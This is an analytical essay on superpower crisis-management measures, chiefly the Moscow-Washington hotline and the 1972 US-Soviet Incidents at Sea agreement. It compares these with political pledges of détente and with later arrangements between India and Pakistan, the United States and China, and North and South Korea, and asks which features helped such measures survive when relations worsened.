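Thompson thought that Fedorenko had gone further than Kosygin wanted. But according to Simon and Simon, Moscow had told Fedorenko to accept a plain ceasefire if he could get nothing better, and then approved the text. Either way, the two leaders could reach each other within minutes, while the diplomats who had to agree on the wording waited hours for instructions. Moscow became so worried about the delay that a deputy foreign minister telephoned New York on an open line to say that new orders were coming.

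### Threats and possible deception

Simon and Simon suspect that the first hotline message was a diversion. In his note of 5 June, Kosygin expressed a general wish to end the fighting and urged Washington to influence Israel, but he proposed no Soviet action and said nothing that needed to arrive within the hour. He mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Before the war, he had inspected the hotline machine and remarked that he might need it soon. They infer that Soviet officials drafted the note in advance, perhaps to gain time while the Arab armies fought on.

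The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Simon and Simon acknowledge that Moscow may not have known how far the war had spread, and no available Soviet document settles what the Politburo intended. Their account of the weeks before the war is better supported. From 12 May to 4 June the crisis grew steadily worse, and neither government used the hotline. When the two leaders wrote to each other in late May, they used ordinary diplomatic channels.

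On 10 June, Israeli forces were advancing into Syria, the ally Moscow valued most in the region. Kosygin used the line to warn that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take whatever steps were necessary, "including military", and that this might lead to a clash between the superpowers. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military".

Some of Johnson's advisers worried that the Soviets were testing them and that too polite an answer would look like backing down. Johnson nevertheless sent a calm reply over the hotline with no counter-threat, but he also responded in other ways. *244. Memorandum for the Record*, which Saunders wrote from the account of CIA director Richard Helms, records that a senior diplomat left the meeting to press the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire. Defence secretary Robert McNamara suggested turning the Sixth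 Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines shadowing the fleet would report the change of course to Moscow at once. Johnson gave the order. Kosygin could therefore receive a mild message from Johnson while his own navy reported that American warships were approaching.

The technology worked well that morning. Times noted in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show that Kosygin's three messages took between 12 and 21 minutes to get from the machine in Moscow to Johnson, including a quick translation. The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. At one point Moscow transmitted a new message five minutes after Washington sent one, which left almost no time to think about what had just arrived.

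The hotline's speed had a drawback in this case. Soviet officials had told a KGB officer in Washington to find out informally, over lunch with an American diplomat, how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened. The lunch took place after the important messages had been sent. If the exchange had turned hostile earlier in the day, the Politburo would have had to decide without the answer. Delay had been dangerous in 1962, but slower diplomacy also gives governments time to learn things that a rival leader would not put in a formal message.

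The crisis eased when Israel stopped fighting. The Americans learned from the televised Security Council proceedings that Israel had accepted the UN's ceasefire arrangements, and they sent the news to Kosygin. He contacted Damascus, where the United States no longer had an embassy. Two weeks later Johnson told Kosygin that they had managed to ease the situation by using the line. Simon and Simon only partly agree. They consider the threat of 10 June reckless whether or not Moscow meant it, and they credit the outcome mostly to American officials' restraint. Israel had also taken the Golan Heights before it stopped fighting.

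Kosygin's threat could also have helped reduce risk. He warned Washington that an Israeli march on Damascus might bring Soviet forces into the war, and he ended by asking for Johnson's views. Knowing this could have helped the Americans avoid a clash they had not foreseen. But the same message could have led them to expect a Soviet attack and prepare their own forces. Its effect depended on how the people who read it interpreted it.

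### The line in 1973 and 1979

In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline. They also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a nuclear weapon that could increase the risk of nuclear war, the first situation in which they required such notice. They used the hotline later that year, during the war between India and Pakistan, and again in 1973, when another Middle Eastern war set them at odds.

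Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. After the Security Council called for a ceasefire, Israeli forces continued to advance and trapped Egypt's Third Army. On 23 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested over the hotline. The first copy of his message reached Washington at 12:36 p.m., according to a note on *145. Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973). President Richard Nixon answered 34 minutes later. He said he understood that the Egyptians had violated the ceasefire, and promised to insist that Israel respect it.

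A fast reply was not necessarily frank. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state, had given what the group calls a "virtual green light" for Israeli violations. Brezhnev had good reason to doubt the reassurance, and the Third Army was still trapped.

The gravest message of the crisis was apparently not sent over the hotline. *267. Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973), sent on the evening of 24 October, called for joint Soviet and American action to enforce the ceasefire and suggested that Moscow might otherwise act alone. The surviving copy is among the papers Kissinger exchanged with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and has no hotline marking. Kissinger later called the message one of the most serious challenges a Soviet leader had ever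 made to an American president, and that night the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide.

For a long time American officials read the letter as part of an aggressive Soviet plan. The historian Sergei Radchenko, drawing on newly declassified documents, thinks it was simply poor crisis management (summary of Radchenko 2018, *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*). If he is right, this was the kind of misreading the hotline was meant to prevent, and it happened ten years after the line opened, between leaders who had used it the day before. On the night of 26 to 27 October, Nixon sent Brezhnev another hotline message, saying that Washington had taken his words seriously and still wanted to cooperate on the ceasefire (*290. Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*). His staff also sent Dobrynin a copy.

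By 1979 the leaders were also using the hotline for disputes that fell short of the emergency described in the original American paper. The Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Decision with Brezhnev-Carter Hotline Correspondence* (1979) shows that President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev corresponded over it that September about Soviet military personnel in Cuba.

Three months later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. According to the State Department, they killed the country's communist leader, Hafizullah Amin, in the presidential palace. Carter (1979) wrote to Brezhnev that the invasion was a clear threat to peace, and that the United States could not accept Moscow's explanation that Afghanistan's leader had asked for the troops. UPI (1979) reported that Carter demanded their withdrawal over the hotline on Friday 28 December and received a reply early the next day. The Politburo had approved the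 reply, and its text, in the University of Maryland's *Excerpt from Minutes No 177 of the CC CPSU Politburo meeting* (1979), begins by saying that it was impossible to agree with Carter's assessment in any way.

Soviet transport aircraft kept landing in Afghanistan, with at least 350 flights since Christmas Day. The hotline had worked perfectly, and each leader understood the other. Brezhnev had ordered the invasion deliberately, so there was no false alarm for Carter to correct. Carter's message arrived after the troops, but it may still have had some value as a warning that the invasion could be a lasting turning point in relations.

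### Rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea

The hotline connected the two leaders in a crisis, while the naval incidents agreement concerned the officers whose mistakes might start one. During the 1960s, American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other. Aircraft flew low over ships, ships bumped each other on purpose, and both sides rehearsed attacks on real targets. In one case, Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan after it manoeuvred to keep them from disrupting flights from the carrier *Hornet*.

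Such encounters had become more common because the war in Vietnam had brought many American ships into Asian waters and the Soviet Union had been building up its navy since the Cuban crisis. Richard Moss, a specialist in US-Soviet relations, gives both explanations in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, drawing on the naval historian David Winkler. When the two fleets met, neither wanted to be the one that turned away.

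In March 1968 the United States proposed talks on preventing naval incidents. On 25 May a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes over the American carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed into the water while attempting another, killing its whole crew. If the *Essex* had fired at the bomber, or Moscow had believed it had, an accident caused by one pilot's bad judgement would have become a matter for the two governments. Even after the crash, Moscow did not accept the American proposal until November 1970. The navies negotiated in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May, and signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972.

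Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, goes through the rules article by article. The main ones tell commanders to:

- stay far enough from the other side's ships to avoid any risk of collision;
- keep out of the way of its formations, and of ships that are launching or landing aircraft;
- watch its ships only from a distance that does not endanger or embarrass them;
- use agreed signals when ships are in sight of one another, and give warning when submarines are exercising below;
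- refrain from mock attacks, from firing or dropping objects near its ships, and from shining lights at a ship's bridge.

Pilots also had to approach ships and aircraft with caution and could not perform aerobatics over ships. The Federation of American Scientists adds that each side would normally give three to five days' notice of any activity that might endanger ships or aircraft.

The naval incidents agreement allowed each navy to keep operating near its rival and watching it. A Soviet captain could still follow an American carrier across the Mediterranean, but he was not supposed to cut across its bow while its aircraft were landing or point his guns at it as if he were about to fire. Simulated attacks were especially dangerous because they looked like real ones until the last moment.

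The agreement set no minimum distance. Soviet negotiators wanted one, but the Americans insisted on general rules of good seamanship, and Moscow gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question. A safe distance for a slow ship in open water may be much too short for a fast one in fog, though a fixed number would have been easier to check afterwards. Moss thinks the case for fixed distances has since grown stronger. Radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure, and American commanders have a duty to defend their ships once they see hostile intent, which is hard to judge when an aircraft comes in low and fast. Two Russian attack aircraft made several such passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in April 2016, while the agreement was still in force.

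During the agreement's first year, the two navies worked out a special set of signals that let captains at close quarters tell each other what they were about to do, even if neither spoke the other's language. At their first review meeting, they also noticed that the rules left out civilian ships. A protocol signed in May 1973 extended the ban on mock attacks to them.

### A yearly meeting without an audience

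Each navy sent complaints about violations through the naval attachés, the officers posted to each embassy, and the two delegations met every year to review them. In another article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler describes a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", which American officials used on material for these meetings. American officers could show the stamped papers to Soviet admirals but not to American journalists.

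Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews of the naval incidents agreement in the mid-1980s, heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken it and say that the pilot would be punished. Schoette thought this was unheard of in arms control talks. The admiral could be candid because he was speaking to fellow officers who understood how such things happen, and because no newspaper would report that the Soviet Union had confessed. Before 1972, *Pravda* and the *New York Times* had often run accusing headlines after an incident. Once a government has publicly blamed its rival, an admission by either navy embarrasses its country.

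Privacy also meant that outsiders could not tell whether either navy punished its offenders or only claimed to, and that a government could conceal its own officers' recklessness. The arrangement relied on each navy wanting to protect its crews, and both had reason to, since a collision can kill people on both ships.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Supporters most often cite a fall from about 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo takes this figure from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral. He does not explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one, which matters because the events range from a rude signal to a collision. John Lehman, the US secretary of the navy, also said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Both men served in the American navy or ran it, so neither is an independent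 source.

American forces were also leaving Vietnam in those two years, which removed one of the causes that Winkler identifies. Détente was at its height, and commanders on both sides may have expected less reward for aggressive sailing. But the Soviet navy was still growing, which should have produced more encounters. The new international rules for preventing collisions at sea cannot explain the drop, because they came into force only in 1977. A fall of 60 per cent in two years is therefore probably too large to dismiss, but nobody can say how much of it the agreement caused.

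The October war of 1973 provides better evidence, because conditions then made accidents more likely. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides as their governments came close to a confrontation. Pedrozo reports that no serious incident occurred between the two navies, and gives the agreement part of the credit. Fear of war would have made captains careful in any case, but they also needed to know what nearby ships were going to do, and by then they had common rules and signals to go by.

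Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more sceptical. According to the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, he argues that American records of the negotiations show both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims. He concludes that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension between them.

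The dispute over distances supports his account of the motives, since each government held out for the kind of rule it preferred. Pedrozo notes that the agreement also raised the prestige of the Soviet navy, which became the only Soviet service with such a relationship with its American counterpart. But none of this counts against the agreement as a way to reduce risk. Schelling had expected enemies to cooperate for selfish reasons, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that the agreement did not directly affect the size or weapons of either fleet. If Soviet crews kept shadowing American carriers but stopped diving at them, the confrontation continued in a form less likely to cause a fatal accident. Zhang's criticism would be more damaging if the new form were just as dangerous as the old one.

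### When a collision is deliberate

That possibility became real in the Black Sea in February 1988, when the American cruiser *Yorktown* and the destroyer *Caron* sailed into Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. The United States claimed the right of innocent passage, under which a foreign ship may cross a country's coastal waters if it does nothing to threaten that country's peace or security. Soviet rules allowed foreign warships to do so only along certain routes, none of them in the Black Sea. The American ships were there partly to show that the United States did not accept these rules. Soviet warships warned them by radio and then steered into both, causing minor damage.

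This resembled the bumping of the 1960s, but no one had misread a signal or misjudged a distance. The Soviet captains knew which ships they were approaching and why those ships had come. The Americans knew that the Soviets objected, and had sailed there to override the objection. Better signals would only have let each side state its position more clearly. The Incidents at Sea agreement was also of limited use because it covered the high seas, and the two governments disagreed about what warships could do closer to shore.

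In September 1989 the two governments ended the dispute by publishing a joint interpretation of the rules on innocent passage, in which they accepted that all warships have this right without asking permission or giving notice. The agreement removed the reason for that kind of collision, but it did not address the rest of the naval rivalry or settle the old argument about fixed distances, which Moss described as still open in 2017.

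A settlement was possible partly because the Soviet Union had a large navy that sailed all over the world, and so had its own interest in passing freely along other countries' coasts. China has taken a different position. It argues that its rights within 200 miles of its coast go beyond fishing and minerals, and wants foreign military ships and aircraft to stay away, while the United States treats the sea beyond a country's territorial waters as open to foreign navies. Since 1998 Washington and Beijing have signed several agreements on safety at sea and in the air that borrow heavily from the 1972 rules, including the ban on mock attacks and a yearly meeting, but Winkler reports that confrontations have continued.

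In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The American plane made an emergency landing, and China held its crew for eleven days. Eight years later two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, tried to snag a cable towed by the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, then stopped directly in front of the ship. Pedrozo points out that a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered civilian ships like these. He opposed signing an agreement with China modeled on the 1972 one, partly because he thought the two countries' readings of the law of the sea could not be reconciled.

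## Whether these agreements depended on better relations

American officials have nonetheless held up the Cold War agreements as a model for relations with China. Susan Thornton, a retired diplomat who was acting head of the State Department's East Asia bureau until 2018, thinks they overlook how different the two rivalries are. She writes for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, that the United States and the Soviet Union reached their agreements during détente, when relations were already improving. Their nuclear arsenals were roughly equal, their ships and aircraft met worldwide, and both governments wanted to slow growth in military spending. China's arsenal is much smaller than America's, most of the worrying encounters happen near China's coast or waters it claims, and neither government is eager to spend less on defence.

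If Thornton is right, rivals can agree on safety measures only once their relations have improved, and risk reduction is hard to separate from politics. The dates of the agreements provide a rough test of whether governments needed better relations to sign an agreement, and whether they kept to it when relations worsened again.

### When the two governments signed

The hotline does not fit Thornton's account. Washington and Moscow agreed on it in June 1963, about six years before détente, when their arsenals were far from equal. The historian James Cameron notes that in November 1962 Kennedy told Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, that the United States had got its way over Cuba because its conventional and nuclear forces were superior. The Soviet Union approached parity in long-range missiles only at the end of the 1960s. A direct line is as useful to a leader with fewer missiles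 as to one with more, and the leader with fewer may have more reason to fear a hasty attack.

Still, June 1963 was an unusually good time for an agreement. Khrushchev's failure in Cuba had persuaded him that confrontation wasn't working, and in August the two governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Cameron describes this treaty as part of a wider set of understandings about Berlin and West Germany. The hotline agreement came just before the treaty, when tension had briefly eased after the fright of the Cuban missile crisis. It shows that rivals can agree on a safety measure without détente, though they may not always be able to.

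The next group of agreements supports Thornton's argument. Between September 1971 and May 1973 the two governments improved the hotline, promised to report nuclear accidents, and signed the naval incidents agreement and its protocol. The strategic arms talks brought together the people who negotiated the 1971 hotline improvements. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the hotline agreements, they were a working group from the two delegations to those talks.

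The naval agreement also depended on the political calendar. Moscow took more than two years to accept the American proposal of 1968, even though a Soviet bomber crew died during that time. After Nixon announced a 1972 visit to Moscow, Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, told colleagues that they had a deal, because leaders like to sign agreements at summits. McKinney (2019), in a review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, also credits the summit with giving the talks urgency. But he adds that Soviet officials apparently had a real fear that their young and inexperienced officers might start a confrontation with the United States. That fear did not depend on détente, though détente probably helped them act on it.

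The nuclear risk reduction centres followed a similar course. These are offices in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock, that send each other routine notices such as warnings of missile launches. John Warner, who had negotiated the naval agreement, and his fellow senator Sam Nunn were promoting the idea in the early 1980s. The two governments did not sign an agreement on the centres until September 1987, two and a half years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power and three months before they signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles.

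The United States and the Soviet Union reached a smaller agreement when relations were much worse. In May 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed adding a fax machine to the hotline so that leaders could send maps and drawings as well as text. Talks opened in Moscow that August. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a passenger jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In November Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on nuclear missiles in Europe. The hotline negotiators met again in January, April and July 1984, and the two governments signed the agreement on 17 July.

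Reagan called the agreement on a fax machine a "modest but positive step" in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1984). Ten days later, the two governments were publicly blaming each other for the collapse of the Geneva talks. Speakes (1984) said in *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on Arms Control Talks* that the whole world knew the Soviets had walked out. The two governments reached the fax agreement in the same months that they were unable to discuss missiles.

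The 1984 agreement improved a line that already existed, so it is weaker evidence than a new agreement would be. In a May 1983 speech, Reagan had also proposed a separate link between the two military commands for exchanging technical information quickly (Reagan Library, 1983), but the agreement did not include one. In bad years, Moscow and Washington agreed on only the narrowest item on the list. The record as a whole suggests that a thaw makes such agreements much easier to sign but is not strictly necessary.

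### What continued after Afghanistan

Keeping an existing agreement proved easier than signing a new one. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put aside a treaty limiting nuclear missiles and bombers, restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union and organised a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. The next yearly review of the naval agreement was due in Moscow on 12 May 1980.

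The review nearly did not happen, according to Winkler in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. In April the United States had sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to the Barents Sea, off northern Russia, to watch a Soviet anti-submarine exercise. American officers counted six Soviet violations of the agreement in eight days, and two more incidents followed. Pentagon officials had already considered postponing the review or moving it to Vienna, and Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the navy, now considered a delay too.

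A legal adviser named Cifrino talked them out of postponing the review. He warned that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach and demand to renegotiate the agreement. He also pointed out that the United States was supposed to raise violations at the review, and it now had several to raise. Two weeks later an American delegation was in Moscow discussing the *Harlan County*.

The Americans showed their displeasure by declining their hosts' usual lavish outings. The Soviet officers were annoyed, and kept reminding their guests that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Entertainment at the reviews stayed frugal under Reagan. The Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 it saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in the Virginia suburbs. Winkler nevertheless describes the talks of 1981 to 1983 as cordial.

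They also seem to have been useful. Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, American officers would raise it at the next review and it would stop. The Soviets had also complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, and the Americans had changed their procedures. These encounters were not always as symmetrical as Thornton suggests, since the *Harlan County* was watching the Soviet navy near Soviet bases, but both navies got the other to change its behavior by raising complaints.

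The agreement faced a harder test after the Soviet Union shot down flight 007. Soviet ships tried to interfere with the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage west of Sakhalin Island, and the United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet and had supported a postponement in 1980, recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, "and they did". At the 1984 review, Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet delegates conciliatory and open about what their ships had done.

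In *Trust Began with a Lie*, Winkler quotes Captain Edward Melanson, an American delegate, on why the Soviets took such trouble over the agreement. Americans regarded it as technical, but the Soviet navy also valued the special status it brought. A Soviet admiral who let it lapse would have lost some of his standing in Moscow.

The annual naval reviews had one interruption, in 1985. That March, a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an American liaison officer. Defence secretary Caspar Weinberger cut the social events from that year's review because Moscow had neither apologised nor compensated the family, and the Soviet delegation then refused to come. *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*, a UPI report in the Los Angeles Times, says it was the first review not held on schedule. Winkler, by contrast, writes that Weinberger himself postponed the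 meeting. The delay lasted only six months, and the State Department said at the time that both governments still considered the talks important.

Weinberger's decision was a small example of linkage, making cooperation on one matter depend on the other side's conduct on another. He made it despite the navy's protests and without consulting the secretary of state, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*. The officers who ran the agreement didn't want Nicholson's killing to affect it. The killing also led the two governments to agree, on the weekend of his funeral, that their army commanders in Europe would meet to prevent further incidents, as NZPA's *Shooting leads to talks* reported.

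Almost all the testimony about these years comes from Americans. McKinney complains that Winkler interviewed nearly every important American figure but used virtually no Russian sources, so his work doesn't show whether Soviet officers thought the rules were fair or only found them convenient. This leaves it uncertain why the rules survived, though the record of meetings shows that they did.

The naval agreement has outlasted the Soviet Union. *U.S., Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea* (McCurdy, 2021) reports that American and Russian officers met in Moscow in May 2021, seven years after Russia annexed Crimea, to discuss the past year's encounters. The U.S. Navy attributes the lack of a meeting in 2020 to the pandemic. The risk reduction centres have also lasted, although they were set up when relations were improving. In November 2024, in the third year of its full-scale war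 in Ukraine, Russia used them to warn Washington shortly before it fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The warning would have given an American radar operator who saw the launch less reason to think the missile was aimed at the United States or its allies.

### Promises about political conduct

Détente also produced very different agreements, such as the Basic Principles of Relations. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it on 29 May 1972, four days after the naval agreement and at the same Moscow summit. They promised to avoid military confrontations, to keep dangerous situations from developing, and not to seek advantage at each other's expense. Because the two governments concluded both agreements in the same political climate, the two make a fairly good comparison.

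The naval rules named acts that a captain could see and report, such as a mock attack, but the Basic Principles did not, and each government read them to suit itself. American officials hoped the text would restrain Moscow in Asia and Africa. Soviet leaders saw it as recognition that they were America's equals, and did not think it obliged them to stop supporting what they called national liberation movements. Keeping the promise not to seek advantage at the other's expense would have required both governments to end much of their rivalry, since most of it consisted of seeking such advantage.

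The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed in Washington on 22 June 1973, started as a Soviet proposal that the superpowers renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger considered this a trap. It would have removed the nuclear threat on which NATO's defence partly depended, and both the allies and China would have suspected a private deal between Moscow and Washington. He spent more than a year making the draft much weaker, with help from the British diplomat Thomas Brimelow.

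In the final text, the two governments agreed not to threaten or use force against each other, each other's allies or other countries in circumstances that might endanger peace. They also agreed to consult urgently if a risk of nuclear conflict arose. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the agreement was only "marginally useful" and doubted whether it had been "worth the effort". He saw mostly competitive uses for it. Moscow could not attack NATO or move on the Middle East without violating the agreement, which also gave Washington a kind of legal basis for resisting a Soviet attack on China.

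Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, soon sent Kissinger a paper warning against unilateral Soviet actions that might lead to disagreements over what the agreement meant. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published the paper.

War in the Middle East tested both pledges within four months. On 23 June, the day after signing, Brezhnev kept Nixon up late in California to warn him that war might break out in the region unless the superpowers pushed for negotiations. Nixon agreed that the matter was urgent but would not decide anything that night. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr 2003) notes that Kissinger resented Brezhnev raising the subject without notice. Soviet leaders learned of the Egyptian and Syrian plan only shortly before the attack of 6 October and did not warn Washington. Both superpowers then flew large quantities of weapons to their allies.

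Brezhnev's message of 24 October used the language of détente even as it suggested that Moscow might act alone to enforce the ceasefire. He wrote that he valued his understanding with Nixon to act jointly, and that everyone who favoured good relations would welcome a joint force in Egypt. The message could be read as the urgent consultation that the 1973 agreement called for, but Nixon and Kissinger read it as a threat to send in troops. They also wanted to keep Soviet forces out of the region, whatever the two governments had promised about joint action.

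That night the United States raised its forces to Defcon III, the middle of five alert levels. Both governments had now threatened force despite an agreement meant to prevent such threats. Nixon thought words alone would no longer work, according to the Nixon Foundation (2014), and Kissinger wrote that he wanted to shock Moscow into giving up the idea. Kissinger and Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, agreed by telephone that the Soviets were exploiting the Watergate scandal, and Kissinger doubted they would have challenged a president who was not facing impeachment.

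The alert did not lead to fighting. In his reply the next day, Brezhnev spoke of observers instead of troops. Dobrynin (1973) recorded that Kissinger, who had just made a show of firmness at a press conference, was clearly satisfied with the reply. Burr credits détente with preventing a serious clash, and he may be right that leaders who had met several times found it easier to back down. But that would not show that the written pledges worked. Kissinger concluded from the war that the United States was now in a central position in the Middle East and that the Soviets had been "defeated", which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to seek advantage.

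### Three rivalries in Asia

India and Pakistan have fought several wars and still dispute Kashmir. They set up a hotline between their military operations chiefs after the war of 1971. In December 1988, during a short-lived thaw, they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of them every January. They first exchanged lists in 1992 and have done so every year since, including after the Kargil war in 1999, a ten-month military standoff in 2001 and 2002, and Indian air strikes in 2019.

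In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended a treaty on sharing the rivers of the Indus basin, which had survived since 1960. The next month the two countries exchanged air, missile and drone strikes for four days. The fighting ended on 10 May after Pakistan's operations chief called his Indian counterpart on the hotline and they agreed on a time to stop. Politicians and foreign governments had been pressing for a ceasefire, so the hotline did not produce it, but it let two officers with authority over the forces settle the details quickly. On 1 January 2026 diplomats in both capitals exchanged the nuclear lists for the 35th time in a row.

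This endurance is not very impressive, because the lists are easy to hand over and neither country inspects the other's sites to check that they are complete. The hotline also went unused when it was most needed, in March 2022, after India accidentally fired a cruise missile, apparently unarmed, that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it at once. India publicly admitted the accident only two days later, by which time a frightened government could have retaliated.

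China, by contrast, has cancelled or refused military contacts with the United States during disputes. The two countries have held talks on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement and have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. Kurt Campbell, a White House official, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room the few times Washington tried it. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled the maritime talks and two other military dialogues. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Thornton reports that at one point the two sides could not agree on which Chinese official should take Austin's call.

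President Xi Jinping agreed to reopen the channels when he met President Joe Biden in November 2023. Beijing had cut them off when tension rose and restored them when it eased, although a safety measure is most needed when tension is high. This pattern is what one would expect if Thornton's objection were right.

In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler suggests that the difference lies partly in who signed. Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the 1972 agreement on behalf of their governments, whereas the Chinese accords are only between defence ministries. China's leaders have repeatedly ordered their ministry to break off contact, usually over Taiwan. Winkler proposes a government-level agreement, which Beijing would take more seriously. That might help, but the leaders who gave those orders would also sign the new agreement, and they could suspend it for the same reasons.

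The Korean agreement of September 2018 went further than any of these measures. At a summit in Pyongyang, the defence ministers of North and South Korea agreed to stop artillery drills near the border, created no-fly zones along it and buffer zones at sea, and removed some guard posts. The two governments presented it as part of a new era of peace. After talks between North Korea and the United States failed in 2019, relations worsened, and in June 2020 North Korea cut its telephone lines to the South and blew up the two countries' joint liaison office.

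The agreement itself lasted somewhat longer. In November 2023 North Korea launched a spy satellite, and South Korea responded by suspending the no-fly zones so it could resume surveillance flights near the border. North Korea then said it would no longer observe any of the restrictions. South Korea suspended the rest of the agreement in June 2024, after the North had sent hundreds of balloons carrying rubbish across the border. In August 2025 South Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung, promised to restore the agreement in stages.

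### What the lasting measures had in common

The measures that lasted tended to be narrow in scope, professionally staffed and little publicized, and they tended to benefit both sides about equally. The table compares the main cases on these four features. The entries are rough judgements, and others might reasonably change a few.

| Measure | Narrow scope | Professional staff | Little publicity | Similar benefit | When relations worsened |
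|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for messages | Yes | Continued |
| US-Soviet naval agreement, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Continued, with one delay |
| US-Soviet political pledges, 1972 and 1973 | No | No | No | Disputed | Had little effect |
| India-Pakistan nuclear lists, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Contents only | Yes | Continued |
| US-China maritime talks, 1998 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Beijing suspended them |
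| Korean military agreement, 2018 | No | Partly | No | Disputed | Collapsed |

A government gains little by abandoning a narrow measure. If India withheld its list of nuclear facilities, it would lose access to Pakistan's and gain nothing in Kashmir. The Korean agreement, by contrast, restricted flights and exercises that each army considered useful, so suspending it gave a government an immediate military benefit as well as a way to show anger.

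Professional staff help sustain these agreements because they meet the same counterparts every year and their own crews are at risk. At the first naval review in 1973, Vice Admiral John Weinel told his delegation to show no interest in Soviet secrets and to admit that the Russians might sometimes be right. When the airline mislaid the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel told Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev that the Americans had not finished searching it, a remark Weinel could never explain. Alekseyev praised his honesty around Washington. But professionals can only protect an arrangement from neglect or a passing quarrel. They could not stop Weinberger in 1985, and Chinese officers could hardly have continued the maritime talks once their leaders had cancelled them.

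Publicity matters most where one side has to admit a mistake. A Soviet admiral could privately acknowledge a pilot's violation, but Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would do so after the Pentagon had released a video of the incident. Publicity does no harm to the exchange of nuclear lists and may even help, because both foreign ministries announce the exchange every year and a missed one would attract attention.

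The US-China talks suggest that similar benefit to both sides may be the most important of the four features. The talks were about as narrow and professional as the US-Soviet reviews, and the two sides kept the details private, yet Beijing suspended them. Rules that make close encounters safer also make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China, where Beijing does not want them. China has few ships off California, so it gains less from the same rules. It also worries that greater openness would encourage the United States to take more risks. If Washington values the talks more than Beijing does, Beijing can cancel them to punish Washington over Taiwan with little loss to itself.

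The two sides need not gain the same thing from an agreement. The American navy wanted safety for its crews, while the Soviet navy also wanted the prestige of dealing with the Americans as an equal. Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China partly because it would give this status to a navy that did not yet have global reach. That argument is weaker now that China's navy has more ships than America's. Recognition as an equal might be one of the few things Washington could offer to give Chinese officers a stake in the talks.

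Thornton's point about rough equality is therefore more convincing when applied to the benefits of a particular measure than to the arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union had unequal arsenals in 1963, but both gained from the hotline. In Korea, critics of the 2018 agreement argued that the no-fly zones hurt the South more because its surveillance aircraft were better. The North mostly complained about the South's exercises with the United States, which the agreement did not end.

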